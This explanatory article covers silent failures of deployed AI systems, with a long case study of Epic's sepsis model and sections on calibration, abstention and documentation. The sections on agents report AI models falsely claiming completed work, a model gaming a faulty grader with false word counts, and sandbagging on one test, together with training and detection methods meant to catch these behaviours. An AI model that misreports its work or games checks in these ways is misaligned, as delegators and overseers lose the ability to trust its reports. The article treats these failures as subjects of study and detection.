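# How organisations detect and report silent failures and hidden limitations of deployed AI systems

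## What a silent failure is and how an organisation comes to know of one

A silent failure occurs when an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces wrong or degraded output with no error signal and appears to work normally. Hospitals use AI systems to rank patients by risk, banks to score borrowers, and public agencies to sort claims. In each case, a wrong output has the same form as a right one, such as a number, a category or a paragraph of fluent text. The people who receive it carry on as usual, and the organisation may rely on a failing system for months or years before anyone there finds out.

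*FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the infrastructure that runs large language models (models trained on large amounts of text that produce text in response to a prompt), separates loud failures from silent ones. Loud failures produce error codes, timeouts and stopped processes, and the usual routine of alert, diagnosis and repair handles them well. In a silent failure, the server returns a success code and passes every health check, but the content is damaged. For example, turns of a conversation may be missing, or a cheaper model may have answered instead of the one the customer requested.

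An error that someone sees is not a silent failure. A clerk who finds a claim in the wrong category and moves it has caught the mistake, but if nobody counts such corrections, the organisation still does not know how often the system goes wrong. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines 22 incidents in one working system of AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions through software tools. It counts a failure as silent when an error signal existed somewhere but never reached a person in a form they could act on. It found at least 28 silent failures, since some incidents contained several, and new ones kept appearing at a roughly constant rate as defences accumulated. In every case behind *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the failing component reported itself as operational, and only bad results downstream or an outside audit exposed the failure.

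A hidden limitation is a condition, unknown to the people relying on a system, under which the system performs badly. The limitation can exist for years without doing harm if the condition never arises. When the condition does arise, the result is usually a silent failure.

The developer builds a system, the vendor sells it, and the deployer uses it in its own work; one organisation may fill more than one of these roles. Ground truth is the correct answer used to check an output, and it often arrives late or never. Drift is a change after deployment, either in the inputs or in how they relate to the correct answer, that can make a model less accurate. Yang, Liu and Liu (2026), in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, are referring to drift when they describe silent failure in medicine as a decline in usefulness that goes undetected while the system runs within its nominal range.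 But a system can also perform poorly from its first day in a new place.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment saves lives, but early sepsis is hard to tell from other illnesses. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records to a large share of American hospitals, built a model to help detect it. Epic was both the developer and the vendor, and the hospitals were the deployers. The model was a form of logistic regression, a formula that weights facts about a patient and turns the sum into a risk score. It used vital signs, laboratory results, medication orders and other entries in the record to produce a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Each hospital chose the score that would trigger an alert. Epic fitted the model to more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare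 Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. By 2021 the model had 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals.

Epic's documentation reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021).

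Michigan's alert threshold was a score of 6. The counts below are for that threshold. The totals, alerts and missed cases come from the paper's abstract, and the rest are calculated by subtraction.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis who trigger an alert, which was 843 of 2,552 (33%). Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who do not trigger one, which was 29,775 of 35,903 (83%). Positive predictive value is the share of patients with an alert who have sepsis, which was 843 of 6,971 (12%).

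A specificity of 83% sounds respectable, and it is not obvious why seven alerts in eight should then be false. Bayes' rule connects the figures through the prevalence, the share of all patients who have sepsis, here 6.6%:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

= (0.33 × 0.066) ÷ [(0.33 × 0.066) + (0.17 × 0.934)] = 0.022 ÷ 0.181 = 0.12

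Patients without sepsis outnumber the others by fourteen to one, so a false alarm rate of 17% among them swamps the true alerts. An alert moved a patient's probability of sepsis from about 7% to 12%, and the absence of one moved it down to about 5%. Overall accuracy conceals all of this. The model classified 80% of hospitalisations correctly at Michigan's threshold, and a device that never sounded at all would have scored 93%. (The report in MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021) that the model classified patients correctly 63% of the time confuses accuracy with the AUC.)

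Clinicians at the bedside cannot see any of this. A nurse who answers an alert and finds no sepsis learns almost nothing about the model, because sepsis is so uncommon that even a much better model would give mostly false alarms. Missed cases are even harder to notice because there is no alert to check. Of the 1,709 patients the model missed, 60% received timely antibiotics anyway, which leaves roughly 680 who got neither an alert nor prompt treatment. Someone can find that number only by assembling thousands of records and deciding afterwards who had sepsis. Sánchez (2026) makes the same point about this model in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning: clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge performance across a population.

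The model could also look more accurate than it was. Its inputs included antibiotic orders, so a score could rise because a doctor had already suspected sepsis and begun treatment. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) compared the model's accuracy at different stages of care in 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations. The AUC was 0.87 using every score up to discharge, but 0.62 using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when scores from after the first sign that clinicians were acting were also excluded. Earlier scores rest on fewer test results, so the doctors' own decisions may not explain the whole drop. Still, a clinician who looked at the chart of a patient under treatment for sepsis would often have found a high score, and would have had reason to trust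 the model.

### The vendor's case and the later model

Epic disputed the Michigan result, partly over how to define sepsis. Epic identified sepsis from hospital billing codes and set its onset as the time when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of the federal health agencies. Karandeep Singh, one of the team's leaders, said in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition with little clinical meaning. Epic replied in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that sepsis has no single accepted definition and that the current international one, Sepsis-3, did not exist when the company developed its first model.

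In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran Epic's newer model in the background at the Mass General Brigham hospitals and scored the same predictions against three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition. The choice of definition could therefore explain a good part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's 0.76 to 0.83, although the older model may respond differently. A different definition would not make the alerts more useful, because clinicians needed them before they had recognised sepsis themselves.

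Epic also objected to the threshold. A company representative told Fierce Healthcare (*Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*) that a score of 6 suited a rapid response team that wanted to screen broadly, that a higher threshold would reduce false alarms, and that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital should do before deployment. Michigan's threshold was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. Raising it would have reduced false alarms but missed more cases. The AUC would have stayed at 0.63, because it summarises how well the model ranks patients across all possible thresholds.

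The company had better evidence on outcomes. At MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland, researchers randomly assigned emergency patients to standard care or to care with the sepsis warning displayed. In Siwicki's interview *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Epic's Emily Barey said that patients with sepsis in the warning group got antibiotics almost an hour sooner. The trial tested the warning together with a team of pharmacists and physicians who responded to it. A weak predictor can do some good with such a team, so the result is compatible with a low AUC.

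Later work showed that the Michigan result was not an outlier. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled the external tests of the original model and found an AUC of 0.65, though two of the three studies came from Michigan. The third covered nine hospitals, with values from 0.54 to 0.72, and exposed a hidden limitation: according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish in people who are already very sick. A large referral hospital could not have learned this from an average across other hospitals.

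All these findings concern a model that Epic has since replaced. Epic began work on a successor in February 2021, before the Michigan paper appeared, and released it in 2022. The new model uses a different technique, which combines many small decision trees. It predicts sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, and each hospital can retrain it on local records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (JAMA Network Open, 2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. The AUC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, specificity ranged from 83% to 96% and positive predictive value from 13% to 26%. The new model outperformed the old one at every site and every threshold. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools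 show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson cited this study in response to the meta-analysis, which drew mostly on evidence about first-generation models.

That is a real improvement, with qualifications. The score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a threshold chosen at one hospital would not work properly at another. With a 12-hour horizon, staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case found. Measured performance also depends on how predictions are counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 for the new model when taking each patient's highest score before sepsis, as most studies do, and 0.62 when counting every prediction separately.

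Michigan's own figures from before and after the change show how little of it a nurse would notice. Sensitivity nearly doubled, from 33% to 60%, while specificity stayed at 83%. But the positive predictive value rose only from 12% to 13%, because sepsis made up a smaller share of encounters in the later study (4.1%, under a different definition). A nurse would therefore have seen about the same proportion of false alarms.

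### From failure to knowledge

An organisation learns of a failure like this one, and responds to it, through several steps. The model's output indicates uncertainty, someone documents the model's limitations, monitoring detects a change, a reviewer notices, someone reports the problem, someone with authority acts, and outsiders are told. If one step fails, a later one can sometimes make up for it, but with a delay.

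The original sepsis model produced a single score, with no useful indication of how uncertain it was. Wong, Otles and colleagues found the score poorly calibrated, meaning that the stated risk did not match how often sepsis followed. The model was documented, and Epic pointed out that hospital administrators could see the full formula, the inputs and the accuracy figures. But those figures came from other hospitals and were based on billing codes. The documentation did not include the model's weakness in hospitals with sicker patients because nobody had yet measured it.

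Monitoring for change would have helped little in 2019, because nothing in the Michigan data suggests that the model had ever ranked patients well there. Michigan lacked a comparison with local ground truth, and hospitals in general had been using the model without one.

Bedside staff noticed the sepsis model's frequent alerts, but not the cases it missed. Anand Habib, a San Francisco physician, described a patient with lung disease whose breathlessness and fast heart rate set off the sepsis warning two or three times a day, and nurses who wondered each time whether they were failing him. At Michigan, nurses reported too many alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after the first COVID-19 patient arrived, and the health system paused the alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later confirmed the increase. Across the 24 hospitals,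 which included Michigan's, daily alerts rose by 43% within three weeks of the first case while the number of patients fell by 35%. The study did not measure accuracy, so neither it nor the nurses' reports showed how many cases the model was missing.

That second discovery depended on someone whose job included overseeing such tools and who had the data to test them. Michigan had asked Singh to chair a committee overseeing its use of machine learning, and he became curious about vendors that disclosed little about how their tools performed. The resulting study covered patients up to October 2019 and came out in June 2021, twenty months later. Other hospitals learned of the problem from a medical journal and the press.

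Many of them kept using the model anyway. In August 2025, Epic counted more than 100 organisations still using the original version and 95 using the new one. Michigan used the original to trigger alerts until it switched in November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers published the result.

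## Why models give no sign of their errors, and how they can be made to report doubt

An organisation would learn of an error soonest if the output included a warning. Many models attach a probability to each output, and a language model can state its confidence in words. These estimates are useful only if they are calibrated, which the original sepsis model's score was not. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare a calibrated model to a good weather forecaster, where it should rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain.

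### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). An analyst takes N outputs with known ground truth, sorts them into groups by stated confidence, and compares confidence with accuracy in each group:

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

n_b is the number of outputs in group b, accuracy_b is the share that are correct, and confidence_b is their average stated confidence. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of zero. The figures below are invented.

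| Stated confidence | Outputs | Average confidence | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.60 | 100 | 0.55 | 53 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 0.60–0.80 | 200 | 0.70 | 130 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.80–0.90 | 300 | 0.85 | 225 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.90–1.00 | 400 | 0.96 | 324 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.060 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.83 | 732 | 0.73 | | 0.102 |

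The expected calibration error (ECE) is about 0.10, so stated confidence is off by ten percentage points on average. This error does the most harm in the most confident group. Someone who trusted the stated confidence would expect 16 errors among that group's 400 outputs, but there are 76.

A low expected calibration error (ECE) does not make a model useful. A sepsis model that gave every Michigan patient a risk of 6.6%, the share who had sepsis, would have an ECE of zero but would not help doctors identify which patients had it. A model can also have a low ECE while being overconfident on one ward and underconfident on another, because the errors can cancel out in the average. The measured ECE also holds only for cases like those in the test.

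### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

A model can be well calibrated on familiar cases and very confident on cases unlike any in its training data. Logistic regression, the technique behind the original sepsis model, shows how. Suppose a model turns one laboratory value x into a probability of disease:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.1 × (x − 50)))

Suppose also that every patient in the training data had a value between 20 and 80. The formula gives 0.73 at a value of 60 and 0.95 at 80. At 150 it gives 0.99995, although the training data included no patient near that value. The formula measures how far the input lies from the dividing line between sick and well, and does not account for how many similar patients were in the training data.

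A classifier trained on cats and dogs divides 100% of the probability between those two categories, even for a photograph of a lorry, and may assign nearly all of it to one of them. Larger models can have the same defect. Methods that estimate a model's accuracy from its own confidence scores are therefore unreliable on such inputs.

### Why language models guess

Language models rarely show users a probability with their answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

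Kalai and colleagues trace such answers to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to produce text that resembles a large body of existing text. They prove that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. In simplified form:

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − (calibration gap)

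The misclassification rate is how often the model would misjudge whether a statement is true, given an equal mix of true and false statements. For a birthday missing from the training data, no pattern separates the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so this rate is close to one half. The two subtracted terms are small, because wrong dates vastly outnumber right ones and because pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. The model will therefore usually give a wrong date. For arbitrary facts of this kind, the error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% wrong.

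Developers could use the second stage, post-training, to teach the model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing never lowers the expected score. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by such scores, so they tend to choose the version that guesses. Post-training can also damage calibration. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that OpenAI's GPT-4 assigned to its answers closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but matched it less closely after reinforcement learning, which rewards highly rated outputs.

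Their remedy is to charge for errors and to state the charge in the question. Let t be the confidence that the examiner wants before the model answers. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score from answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Multiplying out gives p − pt > t − pt, and so p > t. A model that wants the highest score should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds t. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, at t = 0.75 it is 3, and at t = 0.9 it is 9. (The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2.)

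### Answering fewer cases

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence is high enough. Its two measures are coverage, the share of cases the system answers, and the error rate among those answers. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and, if confidence carries any information, also lowers the error rate. In the invented table above, answering everything gives an error rate of 27%. Answering only at a confidence of 0.90 or more cuts coverage to 40% and the error rate to 19%. The model's stated confidence implied an error rate of 4%, so a deployer who used it to set the threshold would badly underestimate the errors.

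*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple form of abstention on 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores and may be off by two or three points because of rounding.

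| Model | Coverage | Errors among answers | Coverage with check | Errors among answers with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 28% | 70% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 47% | 56% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 49% | 51% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | 45% | 54% | 37% |

The check reduced errors for every model, but it also discarded some right answers. Gemini's correct answers fell from 71% of all questions to 61%, and Grok's from 49% to 36%. Each model would therefore have scored lower on an ordinary leaderboard, even though it had become more reliable. The check also missed many errors, because a model that makes the same mistake twice passes it.

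When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the models abstained more as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but not enough. Without the consistency check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, worse than if they had answered nothing. At a penalty of 3, answering improves the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%, so a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right. A deployer who writes "answer only if you are sure" into the instructions should therefore expect some improvement and measure how much.

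The experiment shows that the new scoring would favour a model that abstains, but not that developers would adopt it, or that models trained under it would abstain at the right moments in a hospital or a bank. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, and that sorting answers into right, wrong and abstained is crude. OpenAI says in its plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, that false answers are not inevitable because models can abstain. That is true, but someone then has to handle the unanswered cases, and a deployer with no staff for them will be tempted to lower the confidence threshold.

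### What a correct answer leaves out

Confidence scores and abstention apply only to what a model puts in its output, so they do not protect against omissions. Every sentence of a radiology summary can be correct and deserve high confidence while the summary fails to mention a collapsed lung.

Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, measured omission by giving models the same cases under different instructions. Each of 64 written radiology cases described a lung nodule and an unrelated life-threatening finding, such as air trapped in the chest and compressing the lung. An open instruction asked for all clinically significant findings, a focused one asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, and a strict one asked for the nodule and nothing else. The open instruction was the control. A model that reported the dangerous finding under this instruction was able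 to detect it, so leaving it out under another instruction counted as an omission.

Under the open instruction, all four models reported the dangerous finding in nearly every case. Under the focused instruction, GPT-4o reported it in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. Under the strict instruction, none reported it. The strict result is unsurprising, since the models did as instructed. The focused result is more worrying, because a request for a nodule work-up is ordinary and doesn't forbid reporting other findings. The models did the requested task well, completing the work-up in 91% of cases, so they would have passed a test of nodule assessment.

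More capable models were not reliably better at reporting the dangerous finding. On 24 of the cases, GPT-5 never reported it under either narrow instruction, although technical failures left only nine usable comparisons for the focused instruction. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported it in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96%, and in 96% when the instruction warned that mentioning any other finding would count as a failure. The length of the answer seems to matter. When models were asked a single narrow question about the nodule, their answers averaged 189 characters, compared with 1,770 under the open instruction, and they almost never reported the dangerous finding. With more questions, and therefore longer answers, the Claude models began to mention the finding again, but the OpenAI models did not.

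Shin also tested a remedy. A second model received GPT-4o mini's narrow report and the original case description, and looked for critical findings that the report had left out. It found all 24 omissions, and raised three false alerts on 24 matched cases with no dangerous finding. With so few cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 12%. The task was also easier than it would be in a hospital, because the case description already stated the finding in words. In a separate test with images, models counting ribs often failed to mention a star pasted onto the picture, but this result may not carry over to signs of disease. A pilot on real chest X-rays found similar omissions, including an enlarged heart, but the judges disagreed too much to give a reliable count.

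Models can also leave out their doubts. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) gave four models six business statistics that did not establish cause and effect. In one example, report-writing time fell by 40% after a firm adopted AI, but the firm had changed its workflow at the same time. Half of the 480 trials asked for an academic examination of the data, and half asked for management advice. A response counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as another possible cause. Depending on the model, 92% to 100% of responses were cautious in the academic version, compared with 7% to 18% in the advisory version. Almost all of the cautious advice came from one scenario, which asked how the company should judge the matter. In the other five, which asked for a recommendation or help in presenting one, only one of the 200 responses was cautious.

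When a follow-up asked the model to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships", between 73% and 100% of responses were cautious. The models could therefore identify the problem but had not mentioned it. However, the contrast is partly due to the design, because the academic prompt also asked explicitly about causal relationships, so the two versions differed in the question as well as the setting. One of the tested models, Claude Opus 4.7, also scored all the responses, and a human checked only 50 of them. The safest reading is that a model asked for a plan will seldom mention unprompted that the evidence for it is weak, but will usually do so when asked separately about the evidence. Staff preparing a paper for a board have to think of asking that question themselves, though doing so takes almost no effort.

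### Agents that report unfinished work as done

An agent's final message is often the only part of its work that anyone reads. If the agent reports a check that it never ran, the person who delegated the task has no reason to run it.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, for example in a security audit, and to report what they had covered. They compared each report with the log of the agent's actions, counting a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. By this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%). About four in five of those incomplete runs produced a misleading report. The agent falsely claimed a complete review in 409 and did not mention the gap in 213. It admitted the gap in the other 152.

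The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of these defects, while agents that had read something from every file missed 32%. Splitting the work among several agents improved coverage, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

Developers have known of the problem since at least 2025, when OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed the false claims to graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful, and responded by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The company's later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 94% of their incomplete runs. The test tasks were deliberately hard because simpler ones did not reliably produce misleading reports, so this rate does not apply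 to everyday work.

The rate is lower in everyday work, but still high. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, often alongside real progress. One agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the result to the wrong place. Another reported that a new version was "deployed and healthy" when the healthy service was still running the old one. Sorting out such a claim took the user a median of three further messages.

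How often agents claim success after failing depends heavily on the task. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied simulated customer service, where software could check whether the agent had made the requested change. In some areas the agent claimed success in 45% to 48% of its failures. In a telecoms test, where the simulated customer also had to take steps, it did so in 3%, perhaps because a customer who tries the repair finds out whether it worked. Coding agents that gave an explicit verdict on their own work claimed success in 76% of their failures. A deployer therefore cannot rely on a rate measured on a different task.

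### Training models to report their own lapses

If ordinary training rewards reports that look successful, a developer can try rewarding honest ones separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes testing this on a version of GPT-5. After answering, the model is prompted to write a separate confession that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats therefore keeps any reward it gained by cheating and receives more for admitting it.

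A model might also cheat when it confesses, since the grader of confessions can be fooled too. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to show why honesty can still be the better strategy. Suppose a programming task is so hard that the model has a 10% chance of solving it and a 50% chance of tricking the task's grader. Training will then favour the trick. Even if a false confession would also work half the time, an honest one can point to the trick itself, which is easy to verify. If the honest confession convinces the confession grader more than half the time, the model gets more reward on average for it than for a false one.

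OpenAI tested this by training a model with a grader that counted words badly. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, and it learned to put false word counts after them. As training went on, the grader judged the answers less accurately. The same grader scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

The argument is weaker when a confession reports no problem, because the grader has nothing specific to verify and must check the whole answer again to confirm the report. A model that could predict which faults a grader would overlook might score best by leaving them out of its confession.

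OpenAI reports a 4.4% probability that, in tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke an instruction and then did not confess. As worded, this is a share of all test cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher. That share would be about 9% if the model broke instructions in half of the cases, and 22% if it did so in a fifth. The 4.4% figure also does not apply to ordinary use, where violations are rarer and may be of other kinds.

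Almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not recognise its mistake. This is reassuring about deliberate deception but less helpful for silent failures, because a model that gives a wrong birthday as fact may not recognise the error and so may not report it.

The follow-up by Barak and colleagues used an improved version of the training. After this training, a model that had misbehaved was more likely to report clearly that it had failed an instruction. Results worsened on one test of deliberate underperformance, where the model often reported giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid a stated consequence of scoring well. The researchers also compared confessions with the model's written reasoning as evidence for a monitoring system. The reasoning was more useful in many cases, partly because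 a confession answers a fixed set of questions and can miss problems outside them.

### What a deployer can infer from a self-report

An admission of failure is much better evidence than a claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with the record of their work. All nine reports that the record did not support claimed completion, while none of the 21 reports that admitted partial work or failure conflicted with the record. With only 21 such reports, the true rate of false admissions could still exceed 10%, but an agent has little to gain in training from inventing a failure. A deployer can reasonably send a case to a person as soon as an agent makes such an admission.

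A claim of completion deserves much less trust. In the file reviews, 366 runs covered every file and 409 falsely claimed to have done so. Even if all 366 complete runs had claimed completeness, only 47% of such claims would have been true. A report that mentions no gap is also weak evidence of completeness, because 213 runs had gaps and did not mention them. A deployer can estimate how often completion claims are true for its own tasks by comparing a sample of reports with the logs.

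Software can do some of this comparison. Yang and colleagues built a detector that takes each claim in a report and looks for support in the agent's log. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were flagged correctly. The same underlying model found 60% when simply asked to find such claims. Yang and colleagues also wrote the definitions behind the reference labels, so the detector's accuracy may be lower elsewhere.

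Advani had less success with language models as judges. None achieved an AUC above 0.65 on the customer-service tests, apparently because they responded to confident closing language and did not check what had changed. Simple detectors based on word frequencies reached 0.83. The two studies used different tasks and models, so they do not show which method is better. Both give deployers reason to test an automated checker on cases with known answers before relying on it.

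Both kinds of check require the logs, and a deployer may have to negotiate with the vendor for access to them. The logs also show only whether the agent did the work it described. In the file reviews, agents that had opened every file still failed to report a third of the planted defects.

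## How known limitations get lost between developer and user

A weakness that the developer has already measured becomes a hidden limitation when the measurement does not reach the people who use the system. Suppose a company builds a tool to detect heart failure from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Its training data includes nobody with a pacemaker, a device that changes the shape of the recording. The company then tests the tool on 1,000 patients with heart failure, 40 of whom have pacemakers.

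| Patients with heart failure | Number | Detected | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pacemaker | 960 | 864 | 90% |
| Pacemaker | 40 | 18 | 45% |
| All | 1,000 | 882 | 88% |

With only 40 patients, the true sensitivity for people with pacemakers could be anywhere from about 31% to 60%, but it is well below 90%. Suppose a heart clinic buys the tool, and 30% of its heart failure patients have pacemakers. Sensitivity there would be (0.7 × 90%) + (0.3 × 45%) = 76.5%, so the clinic would miss nearly a quarter of its cases, twice the share it would expect from the company's average.

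The company's engineers could work this out on the day the test ended, but the clinic's doctors could do so only if the pacemaker row still appeared in the documentation, the sales material and the clinic's own approval file.

### From test results to documentation

A summary with room for only one figure will give the 88%. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Mitchell and colleagues proposed a fuller format, the model card, which is a short document that accompanies a model. It has nine parts: basic details, intended use, factors likely to affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The results are given separately for each relevant group and for combinations of groups. One of their examples was a detector of smiles in photographs. When it labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for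 other groups.

A card can report on a group only if the test data identify its members. If nobody had recorded who had a pacemaker, the 22 missed patients with pacemakers would look no different from the other 96 misses. A developer who has the breakdown may still leave it out in good faith, because a group of 40 patients is too small for a precise estimate.

A system card describes a whole product, including the filters, tools and instructions around the model. Developers of large language models publish system cards with major releases. These cards mostly report tests of general ability, dangerous capabilities and misbehaviour, and results for particular groups of people are harder to find. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), developers of the most advanced models rarely report results on benchmarks for responsible AI, a field that includes fairness.

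An intended-use statement is narrower and, for a medical device, sets out the purpose, patients and setting that the maker's evidence should cover. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* (Ardic and Dinc, 2026) lists a clear intended-use statement among the basic expectations of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates such devices. The wording strongly affects how much users learn about a known limitation. "Adults with suspected heart failure" includes people with pacemakers without mentioning them, so a reader would reasonably assume that the ECG tool works for them. "Not for use in patients with pacemakers" keeps the warning but omits the size of the problem and the reason for it.

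An average can hide differences between devices and operators as well as between patient groups. Ardic and Dinc point out that the performance of ECG tools varies with the recording device and its sampling rate, that of heart ultrasound tools with the operator's skill, and that of CT tools with the make of scanner. A clinic whose patients match those in the developer's test could still get worse results because it uses different machines.

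### What companies disclose

Companies also have reasons to withhold what they have documented. Detailed results can reveal where the training data came from, which a company may regard as a trade secret. A documented weakness can help an injured patient's lawyer show that the company knew of it. A general disclaimer, such as that the tool does not replace clinical judgement, gives the company some protection without identifying which patients a doctor should worry about.

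Sometimes the vendor does not have the information either. Many products now run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company may have trained. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of public disclosure, from the sources of training data to the effects of the model. The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use their models after release. A vendor building on one of these models may therefore be unable to find out which groups the model's training data left out.

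Most of the companies published many test results, but often with too little detail for an outsider to repeat the test. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model that has already seen the questions can score well on them and do worse on new cases.

The average score had been 58 in 2024. Wan and colleagues changed many of the indicators and added new companies, so the two averages do not measure quite the same thing. Still, six companies scored lower than the year before, by between 2 points (Amazon) and 37 (Mistral), and some had stopped publishing information they used to disclose. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

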